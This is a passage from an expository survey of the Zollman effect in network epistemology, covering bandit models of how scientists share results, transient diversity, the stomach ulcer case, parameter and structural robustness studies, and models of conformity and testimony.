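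The effect also depends on myopic choice. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman studied a related model, with groups of eight, in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues reran it and measured success by the average payoff over all rounds. The cycle did better than the complete network when researchers tried the seemingly worse option 5% of the time, but the complete network did better when they tried it 35% of the time. With that much exploring, the better option never goes untested for long, so limiting who sees whose results has little benefit.

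Two other assumptions look artificial but seem to matter less. The model assumes that everyone knows the old treatment's exact cure rate and that everyone knows the new one's rate must be one of two values. Zollman defended treating one option as familiar and the other as uncertain by pointing out that scientists have often worked with a theory for a long time before a serious rival appears, so they have a good idea of what it can do. He also reported that a model without these two assumptions led to similar conclusions. His 2010 paper used such a model, in which researchers can hold any estimate of a method's success rate.

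## Transient diversity and the case of stomach ulcers

Zollman's 2010 paper kept the networks and myopic researchers from his 2007 paper but let the researchers hold a much wider range of beliefs. It also named what he thought a sparse network provides, transient diversity, and illustrated the danger of losing it with the long neglect of the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. That case became the standard historical example of the Zollman effect, though later historical work has badly weakened it.

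### Two methods with unknown success rates

Each researcher in the 2010 model chooses between two methods and knows the success rate of neither. Her belief about each rate is a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose height at *u* is proportional to *u*^(α − 1) × (1 − *u*)^(β − 1). The parameters α and β are positive numbers that work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. Her estimate of the success rate is the mean of the curve, α/(α + β). When she sees *s* successes in *n* trials, Bayes' rule tells her to add *s* to α and *n* − *s* to β, so

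new estimate = (α + *s*)/(α + β + *n*)

The sum α + β measures how firmly she holds her estimate. If α and β are both 2, her estimate starts at 0.5, and 8 successes in 12 trials raise it to 10/16, or about 0.63. If they are both 50, her estimate also starts at 0.5, but the same results raise it only to 58/112, or about 0.52.

Zollman drew every α and β at random between 0 and 4, so that a single batch of results would outweigh anyone's starting beliefs. The better method succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 49.9%. In each round, each researcher runs 1,000 trials of the method she rates higher, then updates on her own results and her neighbours'. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had identified the better method.

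Zollman used the example of a researcher working alone to show how someone can get stuck with the worse method. She estimates that method 1 succeeds 25% of the time and method 2 succeeds 75% of the time. She is right about method 2, but method 1 actually succeeds 80% of the time. She uses method 2, gets the results she expected and has no reason to change. If her parameters for method 2 are 3 and 1, her estimate would fall below 25% only if her first batch contained fewer than 248 successes instead of the expected 750, which in practice never happens.

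With Zollman's random starting beliefs and nearly equal success rates, a lone researcher has roughly a 3 in 8 chance of never trying the better method. Her estimate of whichever method she uses soon settles near 0.5, so she never tries the better one if she initially rates it below both 0.5 and its rival.

Researchers in a group can learn from each other's trials, but they can also all settle on the worse method. Suppose seven researchers share all their results, and three begin with the better method and four with the worse. The three are unlucky and get 1,470 successes in 3,000 trials, a rate of 0.490. They would do at least this badly about one time in seven. The other four get 1,996 successes in 4,000 trials, a rate of 0.499. All seven now have nearly the same estimates, so they all choose the worse method. In the next round they run 7,000 more trials of it, and the chance that these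 bring its estimate below 0.490 is only about 1%. The chance is even smaller in the round after that, because the estimate rests on more data.

The networks had the same order of reliability as in 2007, and denser ones again did worse on average. Zollman cautioned against reading much into the size of the differences, which depends on how far apart the two success rates are.

This model produces the same order, which matters because the 2007 result could have depended on one treatment being familiar. In the 2007 model, a community could make a permanent mistake only by abandoning a new treatment that was better. In this model, it can get stuck on either method when the other is better, so the cycle's advantage is no longer limited to cases where the new treatment is better. As with the slot machines, researchers also keep some chance of returning to the neglected method.

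### Diversity that lasts and then ends

Transient diversity is a spread of approaches that lasts long enough for a community to test them and then gives way to consensus. Zollman tracked it through the variance of the researchers' choices in each round. When a share *p* of the community uses one of two methods, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For seven researchers, it is about 0.24 for a four-to-three split, about 0.12 for a six-to-one split, and zero when everyone agrees. In his simulations, the variance fell so fast in the complete network that its line is almost invisible on his graph. Diversity lasted much longer in the cycle and the wheel.

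The variance has to reach zero eventually. When Zollman combined sparse networks with very firm starting beliefs, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, and he counted them as failures. Smaldino and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that any mechanism that prolongs transient diversity improves the solution a group finally agrees on, but delays agreement. They allow exceptions, mainly when the problem is simple or the members' interests conflict. Their claim covers only groups that do reach agreement, so it doesn't justify prolonging disagreement indefinitely.

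The philosopher Paul Feyerabend wanted more lasting diversity. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) explain in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* that he thought an accepted theory's failures often show up only when someone compares it with an incompatible rival. On that view, a rival is worth keeping even when the accepted theory looks secure. This benefit can't arise in a bandit problem, because trials of one arm provide no information about the other. Once the community has correctly identified the better arm, further work on the worse one is wasted.

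Lasting disagreement can also mean that part of the community is wrong. Hallgren and colleagues simulated 16 agents choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning, in a world where the oxygen theory was correct. Half the agents observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and half observed its change in mass. When the agents shared only what they thought each theory predicted, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

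Transient diversity is also different from diversity of personal background. Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues (2023) list several ways philosophers think diversity helps science, including spreading research effort, supplying different cognitive resources and reducing bias. Only the spread of effort is transient diversity in Zollman's sense. People with different backgrounds may well start with different hunches and so try different things. But a laboratory has transient diversity only if its members work on different theories, whether they come from ten countries or the same university.

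Disagreement is not enough either. The four medical researchers who saw both early bad results still had widely different credences, but they all used the old treatment, so they produced no evidence about the new one.

### The ulcer story as Zollman told it

The bacteriologists Bottcher and Letulle proposed in 1875 that an unobserved bacterium causes peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Others began to blame excess acid at almost the same time. By 1900, researchers had reported bacteria in the stomachs of humans, dogs, cats and mice. Doctors found in 1915 that antacids relieved the symptoms, and later reports described success with antibiotics. In Zollman's account, both hypotheses still had supporters through the first half of the twentieth century.

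Then in 1954 a prominent American gastroenterologist, E. D. Palmer, examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. He concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. According to Zollman, this led many researchers to abandon the bacterial hypothesis. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him.

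Interest returned in the late 1970s, when gastroenterologists recognised that acid treatment controlled ulcers without curing them. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall argued that it caused ulcers. They met such resistance that Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The bacterial explanation won general acceptance only after 1994, according to *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009), which traces citations in ulcer research. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

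Zollman thought that the individual scientists had behaved reasonably, and that Palmer's study had been too influential. If fewer people had read or believed it, some scientists might have kept looking for bacteria, and doctors might not have spent 30 years using the worse treatment.

The story fits Zollman's model imperfectly, even as he tells it. In the model, misleading results arise by chance, and more trials tend to correct them. Palmer's sample was large, and his error came from the stain he used to look for bacteria under the microscope. Zollman calls it a Gram stain, while Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, identify it as haematoxylin and eosin, which shows tissue structure very well. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain, which shows *Helicobacter* well. Another thousand biopsies with Palmer's stain would probably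 have led to the same error.

Calling acid treatment the "worse treatment" also understates how well it worked. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* reports that it healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% with a placebo. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the aim is to heal the present ulcer or to stop ulcers coming back, whereas in a bandit problem everyone agrees on what counts as a success.

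### What the medical journals contain

If Palmer ended research on the bacterial hypothesis, we would expect to find earlier research on it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, looked for it in the PubMed database of medical literature. They collected English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 that PubMed classifies as being about the causes of peptic ulcers. They searched the text of 162 of these for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are spiral bacteria) and read each match in context.

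Only four articles mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. By contrast, 145 contained the string "acid". Researchers seem to have largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published anything against it.

A broader search of the database gives no sign of a collapse after 1954 either. In 1943–1953, 10 of the 2,579 records mentioning peptic ulcers also contained a word beginning with "bacter". In 1954–1964, 13 of 3,251 did, so the share was about 0.4% in both periods. Most of the ten earlier articles were not about bacteria as a cause of ulcers.

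Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. One of these bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, traced ulcers to infections around the mouth and recommended removing the infected tissue. Doctors had largely rejected this approach by 1940. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers, and in the 1940s he introduced an operation that treated them by cutting the nerve controlling acid secretion. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By 1950 some researchers thought that ulcers had many causes at once, so they did not face the choice between two options that the model assumes.

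The search covered only one database and one language, and software had classified many of the articles, so the search may have missed some on bacteria. Citation records for the period were too sparse to show how many people cited Palmer. Since the search begins in 1943, it also can't show when the bacterial hypothesis lost its support. Perhaps widely shared failures to replicate Rosenow's work put researchers off bacteria altogether, which would be closer to what Zollman had in mind, but that would be a new historical claim and would need evidence. As an account of what Palmer did, the received story now looks unlikely.

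Šešelja and Straßer drew almost the opposite lesson from Zollman's, suggesting that ulcer researchers had shared too little information. In 1940 two researchers, Freedberg and Barron, had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed the value of silver staining. Palmer cited their paper, yet nobody seems to have used it to challenge his method. The evidence from Lykoudis's patients also failed to spread. Šešelja and Straßer acknowledge that their suggestion needs more study, but it points to a benefit of communication that Zollman's model omits. Researchers in the model accept every result at face value, so sharing results more widely never makes anyone more likely to notice a faulty method.

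Zollman does not appear to have published a direct reply. His 2010 paper does contain a partial defence, since he conceded that such speculation was probably idle if one considered only ulcers. He used the case to introduce a more general question, and his simulations don't depend on it.

### What a case can lend a simulation

A historical case can show that the conditions described in a model occur in real science. The ulcer case still partly does this, because for decades few researchers pursued a good hypothesis, and Šešelja and Straßer argue that it was worth pursuing in the 1950s. A case can also show what a model leaves out, such as faulty instruments and critical readers.

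Showing from a case that fewer ties would have helped is much harder, because Zollman's claim is about how often communities fail. A single failure in a well-connected field could happen whether or not the connections made failure more likely. To test the claim, historians would need to compare many research communities with different patterns of contact, including communities that succeeded.

Without such a comparison, the simulations show that the mechanism is possible but not how often it operates. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja classes most simulations of science by philosophers as theoretical abstractions, useful mainly for exploring ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with simulations in the sociology of science, which were more often checked against empirical studies.

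Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a replacement for the ulcer case. A replacement would need a community that pursued the better theory and then dropped it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. They argue that communities rarely reject a theory so completely, because some scientists usually keep defending the theory, which leads to a controversy. They name Mendel's genetics and continental drift as other famous cases of neglect, but don't think the spread of misleading results explains either.

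However, the rarity of examples is only weak evidence against the effect. Historians can recognise that a community dropped the better theory only if someone later returned to it, and in the model a community that drops a theory never returns to it.

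## How hard the problem must be for the effect to appear

The 8-point gap between the cycle and the complete network comes from one very hard problem, in which the new treatment cures 501 patients in a thousand and the old one cures 500. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model on a wide range of other problems, most of them easier. They detected no gap over much of that range.

### The parameter study

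They varied the new treatment's cure rate from 0.501 to 0.7 and kept the old treatment's at 0.5. Batches ranged from 1 patient to 6,000, or to 10,000 in one series, and groups ranged from 4 researchers to 100. They simulated each combination they tried at least 10,000 times, but they could not try every combination because close cure rates, small batches and large cycles took too much computing time.

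They compared only the cycle and the complete network, reasoning that if sparse networks are more reliable, the difference should appear between these two. They defined the Zollman effect as the cycle's success rate minus the complete network's. A smaller set of runs on the 2010 model, in which researchers know neither method's success rate, gave similar results.

With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the gap in reliability between the networks fell to less than 2 points when the new treatment cured 51% of patients. The gap disappeared when the new treatment cured 52.5% or more, an advantage of at least 25 patients in a thousand.

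They then varied the batch size, keeping the cure rate at 0.51 and the number of researchers at ten. The gap was larger with smaller batches. When they varied the number of researchers instead, the gap shrank in large groups. With a cure rate of 0.501 and batches of 1,000, it fell to 0.88 points for a group of 100.

### How often a batch misleads

A short calculation shows why the cure rate and the batch size matter. Suppose the new treatment cures a share 0.5 + ε of patients. A batch of *n* patients is misleading if it contains more failures than cures. The average batch has *n*ε more cures than half its patients, and the number of cures varies around that average with a standard deviation of about √*n*/2. An even split is therefore *n*ε ÷ (√*n*/2), or 2ε√*n*, standard deviations below the average. This gives

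chance that a batch misleads ≈ Φ(−2ε√*n*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations from its centre. At 0.501 with 1,000 patients, 2ε√*n* is 0.063 and the chance is about 47%. (The exact figure is the 46% given earlier, since the bell curve counts half of the tied batches as misleading.)

| Patients per batch | New treatment cures 50.1% | 51% | 52.5% | 60% |
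|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 47% | 44% | 26% |
| 100 | 49% | 42% | 31% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 26% | 6% | under 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 42% | 2% | under 1 in a million | practically never |

The formula depends on ε and *n* only through ε√*n*. If the difference between the treatments is ten times smaller, a batch must be a hundred times larger to be equally reliable. Results from ten patients with a 51% chance of success are misleading as often as results from 1,000 patients with a 50.1% chance.

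### Changing one's mind too often

When the better theory has a 51% success rate, a batch of 1,000 trials still gives a misleading result about a quarter of the time, yet the complete network does almost as well as the cycle. One bad batch seldom ends the inquiry, because researchers in a complete network pool their batches and the most confident of them doesn't give up the better theory easily.

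Suppose five of the ten researchers test the new treatment in the first round, and the most confident has a credence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) that it is better. At a cure rate of 51%, each surplus failure multiplies her odds by 0.49/0.51, so she gives up on the treatment once failures outnumber cures by 55. The five researchers' 5,000 patients should produce about 100 more cures than failures, with a standard deviation of about 71. A surplus of 55 failures is 2.2 standard deviations below that, and the probability of a surplus at least that large is about 1.4%. Later rounds add less than one percentage point to her risk of giving up. At a cure rate of 52.5%, her first-round risk is less than 1 in 10,000.

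Now suppose she reconsiders after every patient instead of waiting for all 5,000. At a cure rate of 51%, the chance that failures will ever outnumber cures by 55 is (0.49/0.51)^55, or 11%. The treatment and the patients are the same, but she has many more opportunities to quit during a bad run.

At Zollman's cure rate of 50.1%, even a round of 5,000 patients provides little evidence. The researcher would need to see 549 more failures than cures to give up, and a round typically changes that difference by about 70 in either direction. Her beliefs shift in small steps over many rounds, and she can quit after any of them, so her risk of giving up is again close to 11%. An even harder problem would barely raise the complete network's failure rate, which can't go much above 11% for ten researchers with random starting credences.

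Rosenstock and colleagues explain the effect of batch size in much the same way. A researcher needs about the same total number of results to settle on a belief, whatever the batch size. In a cycle with batches of 20, she sees 60 results per round, so she has 1,200 after 20 rounds. With batches of 100, she sees 300 per round and reaches 1,200 in four rounds. (The paper gives about 12 rounds, but 1,200 divided by 300 is 4.) Smaller batches therefore make her act on shorter runs of evidence, which are more likely to mislead, even though she sees about as much evidence in the end.

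### What a larger group adds

Rosenstock and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in large groups to the amount of data their members share. At a cure rate of 50.1%, this seems to explain only a small part of the narrowing. The earlier estimate of the complete network's failure rate, 1/(*N* − 1), is close to the simulated rate for 100 researchers even though it ignores how much data arrives each round.

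The estimate falls with group size because a larger group is likely to include someone with a higher starting credence. The highest of 100 random credences is typically about 0.99, against about 0.9 for the highest of ten. Sharing data has limited benefit because, by the time the last optimist begins to doubt the new treatment, few others are still testing it.

A large group lacks this protection if its members all start with the same moderate credence. If 100 researchers in a complete network all started with a credence of 0.66, they would see 100,000 results in the first round. By the same kind of calculation, they would still abandon the better treatment about one time in four.

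The network also matters little in very small groups. Three researchers in a cycle are all each other's neighbours, so the cycle is a complete network. In a group of four, each researcher has two neighbours in the cycle and three in the complete network. In some of their series, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the gap grew from four researchers to about ten before it began to shrink. Small groups also fail more often because all their researchers are more likely to start with credences below 0.5, in which case nobody ever tries the new treatment, whatever the network. This happens in one run out of 16 with four researchers and one in 1,024 with ten.

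For large groups, the cycle's delay is very long relative to its gain in reliability. With 100 researchers, the gain is 0.88 percentage points and the delay is 1,957 rounds. By the same calculation as before, the new treatment might have to stay in use for more than 200,000 rounds to make up for the delay. That is over a hundred times as long as the delay, compared with about twelve times for ten researchers.

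### What counts as a hard problem

In this literature, a problem is hard when the theories' success rates are close, batches are small or researchers are few, so that misleading results can easily sway the community. As a check, Rosenstock and colleagues measured difficulty by the average time a group took to settle. The effect also tended to be larger in settings where groups took longer.

Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. A cycle of 100 researchers is slow even when the evidence is clear, mainly because information has a long way to travel. Rosenstock and colleagues reduced this problem by plotting groups of 6 to 20 separately from groups of 50 and 100.

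The simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) fit the same pattern. They compared networks in which ties come and go with several fixed networks, using batches of ten and 10,000 runs per network. Groups reached the wrong consensus only in isolated cases, all in the complete network and on the more difficult problems. The paper attributes the absence of wrong consensus in the other networks to their size. The changing network reached the correct consensus less often than most of the fixed ones, so having fewer contacts at any one time did not guarantee success.

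In his survey, Zollman accepts that the value of diversity depends critically on how difficult the problem is, citing Rosenstock and colleagues. He adds that people are likely to solve an easy problem on their own, so a group gains little by keeping them diverse.

This is more cautious than the 2007 footnote in which Zollman wrote that the networks rank in the same order at any setting. Rosenstock and colleagues correct that footnote but allow that the cycle may always keep some advantage, too small for their simulations to detect.

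If both networks succeed about 99.9% of the time, 10,000 runs of each measure the gap between their success rates with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, so an advantage of less than about 0.1 points would usually go undetected. Zollman's claim about the order may therefore be literally true, but an advantage of less than one run in a thousand would seldom justify a slower network.

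### From the simulations to real communities

The implications of these results for science depend on the purpose of Zollman's model. If the model were meant only to refute the claim that more communication always helps, one setting where it hurts would be enough. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that Zollman and his readers have also used the model to suggest that the effect might occur in real research communities and so deserves further study. For that purpose, they think, it matters how widely the effect holds.

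Their argument runs as follows:

1. In the model, sparse networks improve reliability only when the problem is hard.
2. The model leaves out so much that nobody can say with confidence which real communities face problems that are hard in this sense, or whether a different model would describe them better.
3. A result that holds under many conditions is more likely to apply to a real community than one that holds under few.
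4. So the simulations should reduce our confidence that sparse networks regularly help real communities.

The first step is well supported for this model. The third is more controversial, and Rosenstock and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers reject the idea that robustness supports a model's results. But the argument depends on only a modest version of that idea. Someone who knows that an effect requires certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are, should be less confident of finding the effect than if it required no special conditions.

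Rosenstock and colleagues conclude only that confidence should fall "to some degree", and they mention another model and two experiments that found something similar to the Zollman effect. They also found that network effects faded on easier problems when researchers sometimes explored.

In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published abstract omits this phrase and says only that the findings motivate discussion of whether and how such models can inform real communities.

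Rosenstock and colleagues gave two reasons for the stronger claim in their preprint. One was that a community cannot know in advance whether its problem is hard, because that depends on how much better one theory is than another, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. They considered the reply that a community could use rough probabilities, and answered that the model is too idealised for anyone to say which quantity in the world corresponds to which number in the model.

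That reason better supports being uncertain about sparse networks than warning against them. The cycle was not detectably less reliable at any setting, so if a community doesn't know how hard its problem is, the case against the cycle must rest on its slowness. The preprint's other reason was that there is always a better way to improve reliability. A community could recruit more researchers or run larger batches and gain as much accuracy without waiting so many extra rounds.

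Adding researchers and patients costs money, however. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared network density with community size, the strength of starting beliefs, methods of learning and weak ties. They agree that removing ties is only one way to make a community more accurate when the choice is difficult. But they found that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources, so a comparison of these measures should include resources as well as the number of rounds.

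### Whether open questions are usually hard

Defenders of the effect can reply that hard problems are likely to be common in active research. If one treatment were clearly better, a few trials would settle the matter and researchers would move on. Questions that remain open for years are disproportionately those with weak or conflicting evidence. On this view, it matters little that the effect is absent from most of the settings Rosenstock and colleagues tried, because those settings were not a sample of the problems scientists work on.

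The batch formula gives this reply some support. When Rosenstock and colleagues summarised the combined influence of cure rate and group size, they held batches at 1,000 trials and found no effect over most of the range. But 1,000 trials are enough to distinguish a 60% cure rate from a 50% one almost every time, and many studies are smaller. With 40 patients and a true rate of 55%, about 26% of batches are misleading, the same share as with 1,000 patients and a true rate of 51%.

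Such cases may also matter more than Zollman's own, even though the effect on reliability is largest when the two treatments are nearly equal. If the better treatment cures 50.1% of patients, a community that settles on the worse one loses one cure per thousand patients, so an 8-point improvement in reliability yields 8 more cures per 100,000. If the better treatment cured 60%, and studies were small enough that less communication still improved reliability by just 1 point, the gain would be 100 cures per 100,000.

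This is still an argument about which problems are likely to be hard, and a count of real problems could show that it is wrong. A question may also stay open for reasons the model leaves out, such as a faulty instrument or disagreement about what counts as success. Fewer ties between researchers would not obviously help in those cases.

Rosenstock and colleagues argue that even if most open questions are hard, it would be better to let everyone see all the data and prevent hasty decisions in some other way. Good data are scarce on hard problems, and a sparse network lets each researcher see only some of them. In a cycle of ten, each researcher sees at most three of the ten batches that the group produces each round. To prevent hasty decisions, researchers could be more stubborn or more willing to explore, or a field could require a certain amount of data before anyone accepts or rejects a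 theory. Rosenstock and colleagues compare such a requirement to the standards that social scientists have introduced in response to failed replications.

The example of the researcher with a credence of 0.9 shows how a data requirement could work. Her risk of abandoning the better treatment fell from 11% when she reconsidered after every patient to about 2% when she waited for 5,000 results at a time, even though she still used every result.

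But someone has to decide how much data to require. If the cure rate were 50.1% instead of 51%, a researcher would need to wait for 500,000 results at a time to get the same protection. To choose between 5,000 and 500,000, a field would need some idea of how much the treatments differ, which, according to the preprint, a community cannot know in advance. Requiring too little data would give little protection, and requiring too much would keep researchers working on the worse treatment for longer. Data standards avoid the waste of a sparse network, but they involve a similar choice between speed and reliability.

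## Whether the effect survives other models of communication and theory choice

Rosenstock and colleagues varied the numbers in Zollman's model but kept its rules. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, distinguishes between robustness to parameters and robustness to structure. A result is robust to parameters if it holds when quantities such as batch size change, and robust to structure if it holds when the model's rules change, such as those for what researchers tell each other or how they choose a theory.

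Structural tests matter because every model contains assumptions that nobody believes. *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, by Frey and Šešelja, illustrates this with a joke model from the economist Paul Pfleiderer. The model concludes that people should drink alcohol during all their waking hours, because it assumes away liver disease, job loss and every other harm. Varying a parameter such as the strength of the drinks would not expose the problem, but a structural test that put liver disease back into the model would.

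The researchers in Zollman's model share raw results, believe everything they receive and change theories as soon as the evidence favours another. Real scientists also criticise results, hesitate, argue, imitate each other and often report only their conclusions, and modellers have studied the effect of each of these behaviours.

### Criticism and delay

In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2018), Frey and Šešelja modified Zollman's 2010 model, in which nobody knows either theory's success rate. They let the success rates change as research went on and let researchers criticise each other's work. They also made researchers slow to abandon a theory and had them treat two theories as equally promising if the theories' estimated success rates were close enough.

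When researchers were cautious about switching theories, the cycle was no longer better than the complete network, so full sharing was not necessarily harmful even on hard problems. Caution removed the cycle's advantage, which criticism alone had not done, because it keeps researchers working on different theories for a while, as a sparse network does.

The earlier example of seven researchers shows how much a short delay can help, even when everyone sees all the results. After an unlucky round for the three who used the better method, all seven chose the worse one, and there was about a 1% chance that they would switch back after the next round. If everyone instead waits one more round before switching, the three run another 3,000 trials of the better method and the four run another 4,000 of the worse one. The chance that the better method then has the higher estimate is about 25%.

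This shows that a community can get the benefit of a sparse network without having one, but not that full sharing is generally better. Frey and Šešelja describe the effect of connectedness as highly dependent on context.

### Arguments and replies

A larger change is to replace success counts with arguments. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016) objects that earlier models reduce scientific interaction to a simple update on new evidence. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018) developed the argument-based approach further in *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction*.

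In these models, each theory is a set of arguments, and each argument stands for a study. Some arguments attack the rival theory, and others answer such attacks. Scientists explore the arguments gradually and share what they find. They can judge a theory by how many unanswered attacks they know of. The better theory is the one that can answer every attack, but nobody knows at the start which it is.

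Šešelja reports that, under a variety of conditions, the better connected the scientists were, the more likely they were to settle on the better theory. One of the two reasons she gives is that a scientist needs detailed knowledge of the arguments to judge a theory correctly. Suppose all three objections to theory X can be answered, but neither of the two objections to theory Y can. A scientist who has heard all the objections but none of the replies counts three problems for X and two for Y, so she works on the wrong theory. In a bandit problem, a researcher who misses some results has a smaller sample, but the sample isn't slanted in this way.

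The other reason is that scientists in this model learn about a theory while working on its rival. When someone attacks their theory, they learn an argument from the other side. The model therefore lacks one of the two features Zollman said his trap required, namely that work on the old theory provides no evidence about the new one.

The argument models limit where Zollman's explanation applies, but they do not contradict it. The bandit model may fit quite well when doctors test two drugs in separate trials, while the argument model is a better fit when two theories, like phlogiston and oxygen, make different predictions about the same measurements.

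### Pressure to conform

In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) model researchers who want to match their neighbours as well as to succeed. They motivate the model with the case of Charles Maitland, a physician of the early 1700s who knew that variolation, a forerunner of vaccination, protected people from smallpox. Maitland had overseen the procedure on a child in Turkey, but he hesitated to perform it in front of his British colleagues.

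They again used the 2010 model, but changed how researchers choose between methods. Each researcher gives each method a score and uses the one with the higher score:

score = estimated success rate + *k* × (neighbours using this method − neighbours using the other)

The number *k* measures the pressure to conform. Suppose a researcher knows that one method succeeds 55% of the time and the other 50%, so the better method starts with an advantage of 0.05. If more of her neighbours use the worse method than the better one, each extra neighbour reduces that advantage by 2*k*, by adding *k* to the worse method's score and subtracting *k* from the better one's. If *k* is 0.1, one extra neighbour reduces the advantage by 0.2, so the researcher uses the worse method. If *k* is 0.0005, even nine neighbours who all use the worse method reduce it by only 0.009, so she still uses the better one.

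In random networks of ten researchers, the group settled on the better method in 96% of runs when the pressure, *k*, was 0.0005, but in only 55% when it was 0.1. When there were five methods, one of them better than the rest, groups under strong pressure (*k* = 0.5) settled on the best one 19% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Groups under no pressure did so more than 88% of the time.

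The cycle's advantage grows with this change. Under weak pressure, the complete network was slightly less likely than the others to reach a correct consensus, which Weatherall and O'Connor attribute to the Zollman effect. When *k* was 0.1, the cycle ended up with the better method in 87% of runs and the wheel in 57%.

This larger gap comes from pressure to conform more than from misleading results. In a cycle, a researcher on the border between two groups has one neighbour using each method, so the pressures cancel and she follows the evidence. In a complete network, she usually faces a majority using one method. In a wheel, the researcher at the centre has the most influence and is also under the most pressure.

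Conformity can also lead everyone in a community to use the worse method, even when some members privately know that the other is better. As in Zollman's trap, nobody then produces new evidence about the better method, but these members need the willingness to act on what they already believe rather than more evidence.

When scientists feel pressure to conform, removing ties can do harm if it leaves cliques. When two tightly connected groups had a single tie between them and the pressure was strong enough, they settled permanently on different methods in 25% to 50% of runs. The member with the outside tie learned which method was better, but pressure from her own group kept her from using it.

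In this model, the same ties carry both data and social pressure. A community might do better still if everyone saw all the data but felt pressure from only a few colleagues. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest this for further work.

### Conclusions without the data

Another group of models lets people report what they believe but not why. Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson built one called Laputa, in which people assert a claim when they are sure enough of it, and listeners weigh the assertion by how much they trust the speaker. Frequent communication in this model could produce a wrong consensus or divide the group. In 2017 they advised researchers to "publish late, publish rarely", because a well-connected community may otherwise flood itself with recycled, low-quality information.

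Their advice resembles Zollman's result, but the mechanism is different. Repeating an assertion adds no evidence, but listeners may count each repetition as new evidence. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), Assaad tested how much such differences matter by giving the same evidence to groups that communicated in different ways.

Each group has ten scientists, who start with a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis that is in fact true. In each of 100 rounds, every scientist runs one test, which is positive with probability *f*. Assaad varied *f* from 0.51, where a test reveals very little, to 0.9, and gave each scientist between two and eight neighbours. He then compared four ways of using the results:

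- Without communication, scientists use only their own tests.
- With data sharing, they also see their neighbours' test results.
- With averaging, half of a scientist's credence comes from her own evidence and half from her neighbours' average credence.
- With testimony, scientists say only whether they think the hypothesis is true, and listeners treat each statement like another test result.

When scientists interpreted their tests correctly, data sharing gave the most accurate beliefs, followed by averaging, and both did better than no communication. Testimony did worse than no communication and was the only method that led whole groups to agree on the wrong answer.

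Testimony can keep a group from correcting an early error. Suppose each of ten scientists has eight neighbours, and seven of the ten first tests are negative. Each scientist keeps a tally, adding one for every positive test or statement she counts and subtracting one for every negative. After the first round, her own test and her neighbours' eight statements bring her tally to −3 or −5. Her next test can raise it by only one, so she still says that the hypothesis is false, and so do all her neighbours. From then on, her own test can add at most one per round while her neighbours' statements subtract eight, so the group never recovers. With *f* at 0.51, about 16% of groups would start this badly, and with *f* at 0.6 about 5% would.

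The same bad start does little damage if the scientists share data. Each then sees nine new test results per round. With *f* at 0.6, these raise her tally by 1.8 on average, so even from −5 she should be back above zero in about three rounds.

Data sharing did worse than no communication in one case, where Assaad gave scientists random biases, so that some counted every result as a little more favourable to the hypothesis than it was, and others as a little less. With *f* at 0.51, a positive test should multiply the odds on the hypothesis by about 1.04. The most negatively biased scientist multiplies them by 0.94, so she counts even a positive test against the hypothesis, and more data makes her more certain of the wrong answer.

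On average, this bias outweighs the evidence when *f* is below about 0.61. This agrees well with Assaad's simulations, where some scientists settled on the wrong answer when *f* was between 0.51 and 0.6. Averaging worked best for biased groups, because biases in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

Assaad concludes that communication is generally beneficial, but his simulation does not test the Zollman effect. His simulated scientists test the hypothesis once every round, whatever they believe, so a run of misleading results can't make them stop gathering evidence. He also averages his results over networks of different densities and leaves the effect of density for later work. He does show that a warning against communication may apply to one kind of message and not to another. Angere and Olsson's warning concerns bare assertions, so it gives no reason to withhold data.

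### Like-minded partners and successful colleagues

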